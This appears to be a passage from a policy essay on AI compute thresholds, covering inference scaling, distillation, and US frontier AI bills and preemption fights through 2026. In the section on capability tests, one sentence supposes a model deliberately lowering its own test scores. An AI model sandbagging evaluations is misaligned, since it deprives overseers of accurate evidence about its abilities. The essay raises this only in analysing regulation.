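The 0.7 fits earlier studies, in which ten times more inference often helped as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. If a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and a user gives it 10,000 times the normal inference, the formula gives 24 + 2.8 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations. By the same formula, a model just under the EU's threshold needs about 27 times the normal inference to match one trained with 10^26 operations.

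Using much more inference compute per answer is inexpensive for someone who needs only a few answers. Ord's round numbers for a model of GPT-4's class are 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. An answer with 10,000 times the usual inference therefore takes 10 million tokens, a millionth of the number used in training. A company could not afford that for every customer, but a criminal group looking for a flaw in one piece of software might be able to afford it.

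The rule of thumb fails when extra inference stops helping. Ord wrote in early 2025 that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the compute might be unable to use most of it, although OpenAI had already shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference helps most with methodical work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming.

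Capabilities that depend on a lot of inference also spread more slowly. If each copy of a model needs 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Anyone who steals or downloads the model still has to pay for the computation to run it. A small model that uses a lot of inference may therefore be as dangerous as a large one in a single attack, but less dangerous in widespread use.

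### Distillation and better methods

A developer can also transfer capability from a large model to a small one through distillation. The large model, called the teacher, writes answers, explanations or whole documents, and the small one, called the student, trains on them. The student can learn from less data because the teacher has already turned a vast amount of raw text into useful examples.

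Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm article, describes a student model that is nearly as capable as its teacher but stays below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, but this may not be enough to bring the student over the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher with a trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Generating a trillion tokens with the teacher, at about two operations per parameter for each token, takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 2 × 10^23. The student's total is about 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the threshold, unless officials also count the teacher's training.

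Legislators have begun to notice this gap. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report in *Beyond FLOPs* that New York's law on frontier models covers models distilled from very large ones, while California's does not mention distillation.

Developers may be able to repeat the process. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. DeepMind started with an untrained network and had it search many possible continuations before each move. It then trained the network to predict the moves chosen through search, which improved the next search. After many rounds, the program reached a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network still played at about the level of a human professional. Ord was unsure whether the same cycle would work for language models. If it did, much of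 the extra inference would happen during training, where it could count toward a threshold.

Better algorithms also make training compute a weaker measure of capability, but nobody knows how quickly. The late-2025 estimates of 6-fold and 60-fold a year differ partly because they measure different things. The lower figure, from Ho and colleagues, describes progress among frontier models. The higher one, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing result, which is easier when they can learn from a stronger model's outputs. The lower figure matters more to a regulator looking for new dangers, and the higher one to a regulator trying to cover every model with a known dangerous skill. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* warns that new frontier capabilities are likely to become widely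 available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

*How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum discussion, estimates that the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, that bans certain American investments in Chinese AI companies if they involve systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and requires investors to notify the government of certain others above 10^23. If the forum estimate is right and later training added little, the compute tests would require notification for investments involving these two models but would not ban those investments.

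Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds make the problem worse by giving developers another reason to use less compute. The effect is probably small at the largest companies, because saving $180 million on pre-training is already a strong incentive. It could matter more for a small developer whose next model would otherwise be just above the threshold.

### GPT-5 and the missing figures

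OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier generations had each used more compute than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue that trend.

Epoch AI attributes the drop mainly to timing. Reinforcement learning gave better returns than more pre-training, but OpenAI probably lacked the data and experience to apply it at GPT-4.5's scale. Experiments on a model that large would also have taken longer, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied as much reinforcement learning as it could to a smaller model.

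In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would give more than 50-fold growth over the same period. The biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform the best of these. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the leading models of that period, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 could still cover many of them.

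Epoch AI expected the pattern to end soon. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further increases would require a larger total budget. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute because they assumed that later training adds little. If the two stages come to use equal compute, their method would miss half the total, and the EU's broader count would work better.

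Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no public estimate of its training compute appears to exist, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast was right. The other closed frontier models of 2026 also appear to lack public estimates.

The missing figures undermine one of the main arguments for the measure. Heim and Koessler valued training compute partly because outsiders could verify it. A cloud company, for example, can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model. A regulator with the legal power to demand records can still check, but researchers, competitors and foreign governments usually can't.

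A developer's total computing does not reveal the size of any one training run. Epoch AI cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but its flagship model's final training run probably shrank. Someone watching only its data centres would have expected a larger run.

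Outsiders' estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute span a roughly ninefold range. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post, assumes ten times the compute of GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^26. The forum discussion puts GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times the compute of the two Chinese models, which implies 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26. Only the first estimate is below 10^26, so outsiders could not say with confidence whether a law with that threshold would have covered the model.

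### How well compute still predicts test scores

Compute still predicts benchmark scores fairly well when developers keep the same methods. The blog post fits a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released over eight months in 2024. It then uses the curve to predict how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4, assuming a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. If the increase was only about threefold, as Epoch AI's lower estimate suggests, GPT-4.5 did better than the curve would predict.

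Capability is harder to predict from training compute when models are trained with different methods. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 later outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute. If reasoning methods improve a model about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, training compute can still distinguish a model trained with 10^23 operations from one trained with 10^26, but it can't reliably rank two models whose training compute is within a factor of ten.

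A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 requires that kind of distinction, because many leading models lie between the two numbers. Outsiders cannot repeat the Llama test on the closed models of 2026 without their compute figures, so the public evidence is weakest for the newest models.

### What could replace it

Hooker would replace the single fixed number with an index of several measures, and examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year. EU poverty statistics also use a relative threshold, counting people as at risk if their income is below 60% of the median. The number of models covered would depend on which ones are ranked. In Epoch AI's median scenario, there are 162 new notable models in 2030, so the top 10% would be about 16. If the ranking included every model uploaded to public websites, the top 10% would be many thousands.

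Each possible measure requires a different prediction. The last two columns give Heim and Koessler's preliminary ratings, which do not include inference compute.

| Measure | What a regulator has to predict | When the figure is available | Link to risk | Difficulty of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Whether capability will keep following it | Before training | Medium | High |
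| Capability tests | Which skills will be dangerous, and whether tests will reveal them | During or after training | Medium to high | Low to medium |
| Effective compute | How fast methods will improve, and which benchmark to use | After training | Medium to high | Medium |
| Inference compute | How people will use the model | During use | Not rated | Not rated |
| Number of users | How widely the model will spread | Usually after release | High for some risks, low for others | High |

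Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know, but a low score does not prove that a model lacks a skill. Small changes to a question can change the result, and a developer, or possibly the model itself, could deliberately lower the score. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute as the main threshold because tests cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of. A compute threshold does not identify those failures either, but it can require precautions before anyone knows what to test for.

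Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra compute. A regulator could assume a yearly gain from better methods, but estimates of that gain vary so widely that the result would be almost meaningless. A model trained with 10^24 operations in 2026 would count as 3.6 × 10^25 in 2024 terms if the assumed gain were 6 times a year, or 3.6 × 10^27 if it were 60 times. The regulator could instead calculate effective compute from each model's benchmark scores, but that would amount to testing capability and reporting the result as compute. Heim and Koessler think the measure is currently best suited to companies' internal use.

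If a legal threshold counted inference compute, a model's status could depend on who uses it and for what. Ord suggests that a law might instead cover all models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus those above a lower number, such as 10^24, if their developers have trained them to benefit from heavy inference. Since leading developers now commonly train models to reason, this would come close to lowering the threshold to 10^24. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines controls on the use of models and rates how ready the methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement are. It describes a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for initial screening but are not enough on their own.

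Users are easy to count after release, and the EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify very large online platforms. A popular model can do more damage if it fails, but user numbers are a poor measure of the risk from a model that someone steals before release or one that a few people use to plan an attack. Heim and Koessler suggest using compute and capability tests to find the most capable models, and compute and user numbers to find the most widely used.

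## Cost and revenue conditions in US bills and laws, 2024 to 2026

American state legislators have mostly kept training compute as their main test and added a second test based on money. Some bills cover a model only if its training also cost more than a set sum. Others cover every model above the compute threshold but reserve the heavier duties for developers with high revenue. Both conditions reduce the burden on small companies, based on the forecast that dangerous models will come from developers who spend or earn a lot.

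### California's first attempt

The best-known early example is SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in the California Legislature in February 2024. Before training a model the bill covered, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely.

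The bill at first had no cost condition. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any others that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well. By July, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), the bill covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud-computing prices when training began.

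The early version of the bill would have covered smaller and smaller training runs as methods improved. The July version would have done the opposite, exempting larger and larger runs as prices fell.

Jack Clark estimated in March 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million, before any allowance for failures. At that price, the bill would have covered only models above about 1.4 × 10^26 operations from the start. The table extends the calculation to later years, assuming that a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, which is Epoch AI's figure for recent AI chips, and that cloud prices fall to match.

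| Training starts in | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $14 million | 7.1 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $6 million | 1.6 × 10^27 |

The cost condition therefore makes a fixed threshold rise by about half every year without any official decision. Training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, the amount used for xAI's Grok 4, would have cost about $345 million at the 2024 price. If training began after the spring of 2027, the same model would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not cover it.

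The leading developers would have stayed in scope, because the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. But the models that fell out of scope could have been very capable. If training methods become three times more efficient each year, a run costing just under $100 million in 2027 could produce a model that would have taken about 1.3 × 10^28 operations to train with 2024 methods.

Cloud prices don't always fall, and a chip shortage could have brought some models back into scope. Coverage would also have depended on technical choices, since training in 16-bit arithmetic costs roughly twice as much as in 8-bit. The final bill would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027 but fixed the $100 million condition in the statute, so the agency could not have kept a model in scope once its training cost less than that.

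A bill in the Illinois General Assembly avoided this problem by joining its two tests with "or". It would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million, so a model above the compute threshold would have stayed covered even if prices fell. But the cost test would no longer have protected small companies.

### The veto and the expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 over concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting.

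His point about smaller models has held up fairly well, because within a year reasoning methods let developers match larger models with much less pre-training. But it was as much a reason to widen the bill as to reject it. His complaint about settings is weaker. It makes sense for a hiring tool, which does harm only when an employer uses it, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous in any setting where that person can use it.

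Newsom then turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of development, and the model's capabilities and effects after release. It describes general features of a developer, such as its number of employees, as mostly unsuitable. It describes compute as the most attractive measure of cost but advises combining it with other measures for most purposes. The report also recommends having a way to update a threshold's number and to replace the measure if it stops working.

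MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency encouraged Wiener to try again. His new bill, SB 53, became the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, although it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It mainly requires disclosure, so a badly placed threshold does less damage than it would have under SB 1047.

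### From training cost to revenue

SB 53 has a revenue condition but no condition on what a model cost to train. A developer of models above 10^26 operations is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. According to a California Legislature floor analysis, the duties for large frontier developers were added by amendments of 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

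All developers above the compute threshold must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents. Only large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

New York began with training cost. The New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), as first passed, used the same two conditions for a model as SB 1047. It also required the developer to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. This added nothing for most developers, because training one model at that cost already met the requirement.

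The total mattered for models distilled from a frontier model, which the act covered if their computing cost more than $5 million. But a company that only distilled other developers' models could have made nearly 20 distilled models at just over $5 million each before the act applied to it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) drops the cost conditions and the distillation clause and adopts California's revenue condition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments narrow the group of developers with heavier duties.

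The change reduces the duties of a company with $300 million in revenue that spends $150 million on training a model, from the full set under the original act to the lighter set under the amended one. But it also widens the law. A company with $1 billion in revenue that trained a model just above 10^26 operations for $31 million, the 2026 price in the table, would have had no duties under the original act and now has the full set.

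Other legislatures copied the new formula. Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (HB 286, 2026) used almost the same numbers, but BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill among those that had failed by 6 March. The federal *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) keeps the compute threshold but combines revenue with spending on AI.

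| Bill or law | Compute, in operations | Cost or revenue | Who updates the numbers, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | The legislature; a state department makes yearly recommendations, the first by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Computing cost above $100 million for the model, or $5 million if distilled; developer's total above $100 million | The legislature; no review |
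| New York, RAISE Act as amended (2026) | More than 10^26 | As in California | The legislature; a state office may recommend changes each year from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | More than 10^26 | As in California | The legislature; a state agency may recommend changes each year from 1 January 2029 |
| Utah, HB 286 (failed, 2026) | At least 10^26 | Heavier duties at $500 million or more | The legislature; yearly recommendations from November 2027 |
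| Federal FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; for the top tier, above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | A Commerce Department official, who can only raise them; a review at least every two years |

The Illinois law also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, which the California and New York laws do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028. Legislators had to predict when there would be enough qualified auditors, and they disagreed about the date. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The FRONTIER Act would require the first audits a year after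 enactment.

### Who can change the numbers

Under the state laws, an agency can recommend new numbers, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its advice should keep the rules aimed at frontier models and well-resourced developers. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

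Taken literally, the instruction to follow the frontier would mean raising the compute threshold, since the largest known training run was already five times the threshold before SB 53 became law. But the department's first recommendations are not due until 1 January 2027, and an ordinary California law passed that year would take effect in January 2028. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would by then be about 37 times as large as when Newsom signed the act.

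New York and Illinois have adopted California's numbers but not its timetable, so the three laws' definitions could diverge if California changes its own first. New York's new AI office can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, but it has no stated power to change the definitions. Illinois's emergency management agency is responsible for recommending updates. The *AI Safety Measures Act*, a separate Illinois bill that stalled in May 2026, would have given that job to the state's technology department.

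The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its numbers without a new law, but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If an increase turned out to be too large, only Congress could reverse it. The bill therefore rests on the assumption that 10^26 operations will never prove too high. The upward-only rule would help developers, who could plan a model knowing that a regulator would not lower the threshold during training, but better methods make the assumption behind it less plausible each year.

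### Testing the $500 million condition

A revenue condition has practical advantages over a training-cost condition. Companies already calculate their revenue for their accounts, and nobody has to agree on a market price for computing. The figure also doesn't depend on which chips a developer used or how it divided its work between models.

For now, though, the $500 million revenue condition appears to exclude no developer publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations. Anthropic's revenue rate rose from about $1 billion a year in early 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. xAI had little revenue of its own when it released Grok-3 in February 2025, but the laws count affiliates' revenue, and Elon Musk also controlled SpaceX, which earned billions.

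The condition could still exempt a fast-growing company for a time, because it looks at the previous calendar year. Suppose that a company's sales rate rises steadily from $100 million a year at the start of January to $1 billion at the end of December. Its revenue for the year, in millions of dollars, is:

(1,000 − 100) / ln(10) = 391

The company therefore has only the lighter duties for the whole following year. If its sales rate rises tenfold again, the rate reaches $10 billion by the end of that year, 20 times the revenue threshold, but the company still isn't a large developer under the law.

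Anthropic may have followed roughly this path. Had SB 53 been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have counted as a smaller developer all year if its annualized revenue of about $1 billion early that year followed a tenfold rise during 2024. It would then have avoided the heavier duties for Claude Opus 4, which came out that May and may have been its first model above the law's compute threshold.

Revenue conditions leave a more lasting gap for laboratories that raise a lot of money before selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $2 billion in April 2025 without a product on sale. At Clark's 2024 price, that would pay for nearly 30 training runs of 10^26 operations. There is no public evidence that the company has done a run that large.

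If a laboratory like this trained such a model and kept it for internal use, New York's amended act would require little of it beyond reporting critical incidents and avoiding misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laboratory would not need a plan for managing those risks or have to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from its internal use, because those duties, like the act's civil penalties, apply only to large developers. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research may therefore be exempt from most of the act, even if losing control of that model would be catastrophic.

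Developers who give their models away can also fall below the $500 million revenue condition. The laws count revenue from any source, so Meta is well above it however little it earns from its free Llama models. But the condition could miss a laboratory that relies on donations or investors and publishes its model's weights. Anyone can modify a model once its weights are published, and the damage it could do does not depend on its developer's income.

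The revenue condition is mainly meant for later years, when smaller companies may be able to afford a run of 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of more than 200 models above the threshold by 2030, in line with Epoch AI's median scenario. If many of them come from small companies, the condition will save those companies and the officials who supervise them much work.

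Whether this is desirable depends on what a model of that size can do in 2030. If large developers have already released many such models and people have learned to manage the risks, lighter duties for small companies are sensible. If better methods mean that a training run of 10^26 operations can produce a dangerous model, the condition will exempt the developers with the least money to spend on safety. The $500 million threshold stays the same in both cases.

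### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose rules that would apply to large AI developers based on a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. The rules would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including its security and its use of unreleased models.

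They argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does, and that a single model's training compute is becoming a poor guide to it. For example, a developer protects all its models with the same security team, and an employee could steal a model before its release. It also becomes harder to say which operations belong to which model as developers spread their computing over experiments, reasoning training and several related models, whereas a company's total spending can be measured without assigning operations to models.

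OpenAI's record in 2025 supports them. Its spending on computing was set to rise, while its main new models probably stayed below 10^26 operations. A law like SB 53 would not have covered OpenAI on the basis of those models, because the revenue condition applies only to developers that meet the compute threshold. OpenAI might still have been covered through unreleased work, since the law includes developers that have only started training a model of that size.

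The usual objection to a spending condition is that small companies can build dangerous models too. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI made strong models with relatively little pre-training compute, and the condition might miss others like them. The California experts doubted general developer-based thresholds partly for this reason. A spending condition could also cover too much, because a large company may spend heavily on AI for advertising or warehouse robots without building anything that could cause a catastrophe.

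These objections are strongest against using company size alone. A law could cover every developer above a spending level, plus any smaller developer whose model shows dangerous capabilities. Regulators would still need a way to find those smaller developers, which is the problem compute thresholds were supposed to solve.

One part of Utah's failed bill came close to company-based regulation. It would have required a large frontier developer to have a child-protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. Once the company's largest model brought it under the law, the plan would have covered any general-purpose model behind the chatbot, even one trained with far less than 10^26 operations.

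The FRONTIER Act counts what a company spends on AI development, including training, security and evaluation. A company spending $9 billion a year would meet the $1 billion condition in under six weeks and the $10 billion condition in about 13 months. Every month, officials would check the total for the previous three years, so a fast-growing developer could meet a condition partway through a calendar year.

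The bill still requires some revenue as well as a model above 10^26 operations, so a laboratory with billions to spend but less than $50 million in revenue over three years would not count as large. The bill's definitions don't explain what counts as gross revenue, which could affect the outcome. A laboratory with $2 billion in the bank at 4% interest would earn $80 million in a year, enough to meet the condition if interest counts.

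Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. It was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). One clause would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

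## Uncertainty as a reason to wait, to preempt or to set an expiry date, 2024 to 2026

Compute thresholds and revenue conditions go out of date because lawmakers choose them before they know how AI will develop. The responses to this uncertainty also involve forecasts. One response is to wait until more is known. In the United States, some supporters of waiting have also tried to make the states wait through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Another response is to legislate now but give the law an expiry date.

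### The case for waiting

An early law tends to preserve what its drafters believed at the time. The US threshold of 10^26 operations, chosen for the models of 2023, was still appearing in new laws in 2026. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may not want it changed, so a mistaken rule can remain in force after better evidence is available. A legislature that waits two years can see which harms occur, borrow from governments that acted first, and use better tests. Meanwhile, existing laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination still apply to people who use AI. The argument for waiting is strongest for harms that are small, frequent and visible, because legislators can learn from each case and courts can compensate the victims.

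The usual reply comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can easily change its course but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and looking hard for signs of error, but his dilemma doesn't settle when to regulate.

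The International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may impose measures that don't work or aren't needed, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when harm occurs. Fast progress makes the choice harder, because a new capability can appear before anyone has finished studying the last one.

Waiting also differs from a long ban on other people's rules. A legislature that waits can act next month if the evidence changes, but a ban takes that option away from the people it binds. Whoever imposes one is forecasting that the banned rules won't be needed, or that they will lift the ban in time.

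### When waiting pays

An invented example shows why it matters whether harm can be reversed. Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule for a new kind of AI model, over two three-year periods. The rule would cost companies $10 billion per period. There is a 20% chance that the models are dangerous, in which case they would do $40 billion of damage per period without the rule and none with it. After the first period, everyone learns whether the models are dangerous.

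If the legislature waits, the expected damage in the first period is 20% of $40 billion, or $8 billion. It then adopts the rule only if the models are dangerous, which adds 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion, for a total of $10 billion. Adopting the rule now and reviewing it after three years costs $10 billion plus the same $2 billion, so waiting is $2 billion cheaper.

Now suppose that nobody can undo the damage from the first period, and that it costs another $40 billion in the second. Waiting then costs $18 billion, and the rule with a review still costs $12 billion.

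| Choice | Expected cost if damage ends with the period | Expected cost if damage continues |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then decide | $10 billion | $18 billion |
| Rule now, with a review after three years | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Permanent rule now | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| No rule for six years, whatever happens | $16 billion | $24 billion |

With a review, the legislature should act now if:

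p > C / H

Here p is the chance that the models are dangerous, C is the cost of the rule for one period, and H is the total damage that one period without the rule would cause. If the damage lasts one period, the legislature should act when p is above 25%. The threshold falls to 12.5% if the damage lasts two periods and to 2.5% if it lasts ten.

The prospect of learning more is a reason to wait mainly when a rule is hard to repeal. In the table, the permanent rule costs $8 billion more than the reviewed one, because companies keep paying for it even if the models turn out to be safe. A freeze costs $6 billion more than waiting, because the legislature can't respond even if it learns that the models are dangerous.

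A developer can't recall published model weights, but in practice a statute can also be nearly irreversible if the legislature rarely returns to the subject. The example also assumes that information arrives by itself. Developers hold much of the evidence about advanced models, so a government that waits without requiring incident reports or tests may learn little. Disclosure rules are therefore easier to justify under uncertainty than restrictions.

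### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a freeze on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) explains that, for ten years from enactment, the freeze would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing laws that specifically target AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Negotiators tried a five-year compromise, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

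Ten years is a long time to forecast AI. A similar freeze adopted in July 2015 would have begun before researchers invented the transformer and would still have been in force when ChatGPT appeared. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training run would use nearly ten million times as much compute after ten years. That rate may well not last, but the sponsors had no better way to predict what states would need to regulate in 2035.

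Supporters of the freeze could answer that Congress would remain free to write its own rules or to end the freeze early. That reply depends on Congress acting quickly, and Congress had no comprehensive AI law to offer in exchange. The opponents included social conservatives, parents' groups and doctors, many of whom were worried about children's safety and other harms that had already occurred, so the near-unanimous vote against the freeze doesn't show that senators rejected the forecast.

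Supporters tried again that November. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) describes a plan to attach a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill. President Trump argued that state overregulation threatened a major source of economic growth. The attempt failed, and on 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

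The president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out within days of the order. The order relied on lawsuits and money instead. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to cancel state laws either.

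Industry groups have supported preemption with a long-range forecast. The chief economist of CCIA, a technology lobby group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Differing state rules may still slow companies down, since states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to the same analysis. But anyone who doubts that lawmakers can foresee AI's risks a few years ahead should also doubt a ten-year estimate of its benefits.

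### Three years instead of ten

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its shorter, narrower freeze would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. In return, large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed outside auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that these federal transparency and audit duties would also end after three years.

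The sponsors justified letting preemption lapse after three years as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged" as court decisions and technology changed, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives a political reason too, describing the shorter freeze as part of an attempt to make the trade between preemption and audits workable. Neither reason explains why the period should be three years instead of two or five.

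Three years would have left little time to learn from the audits. The first were due within a year of enactment, and the rest every six months after that. If Congress needed a year to debate renewal, it would have about three rounds of reports at most when the debate began. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that most of the draft's major provisions would expire on the same schedule, so Congress would create a substantial oversight system and then see it lapse.

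Both sides cited fast progress to support their case. In a statement quoted in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), Obernolte said Congress should act because "artificial intelligence is advancing rapidly." He and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Congress must not wait, and called for a framework durable enough to survive changes of Congress and administration. That is hard to reconcile with a draft whose central duties would expire after three years, unless they expected renewal to be routine.

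Opponents of preemption drew the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objecting to stopping state lawmakers from responding to new harms "in an era of fast-moving technology". Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of Utah's failed frontier AI bill, saying of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

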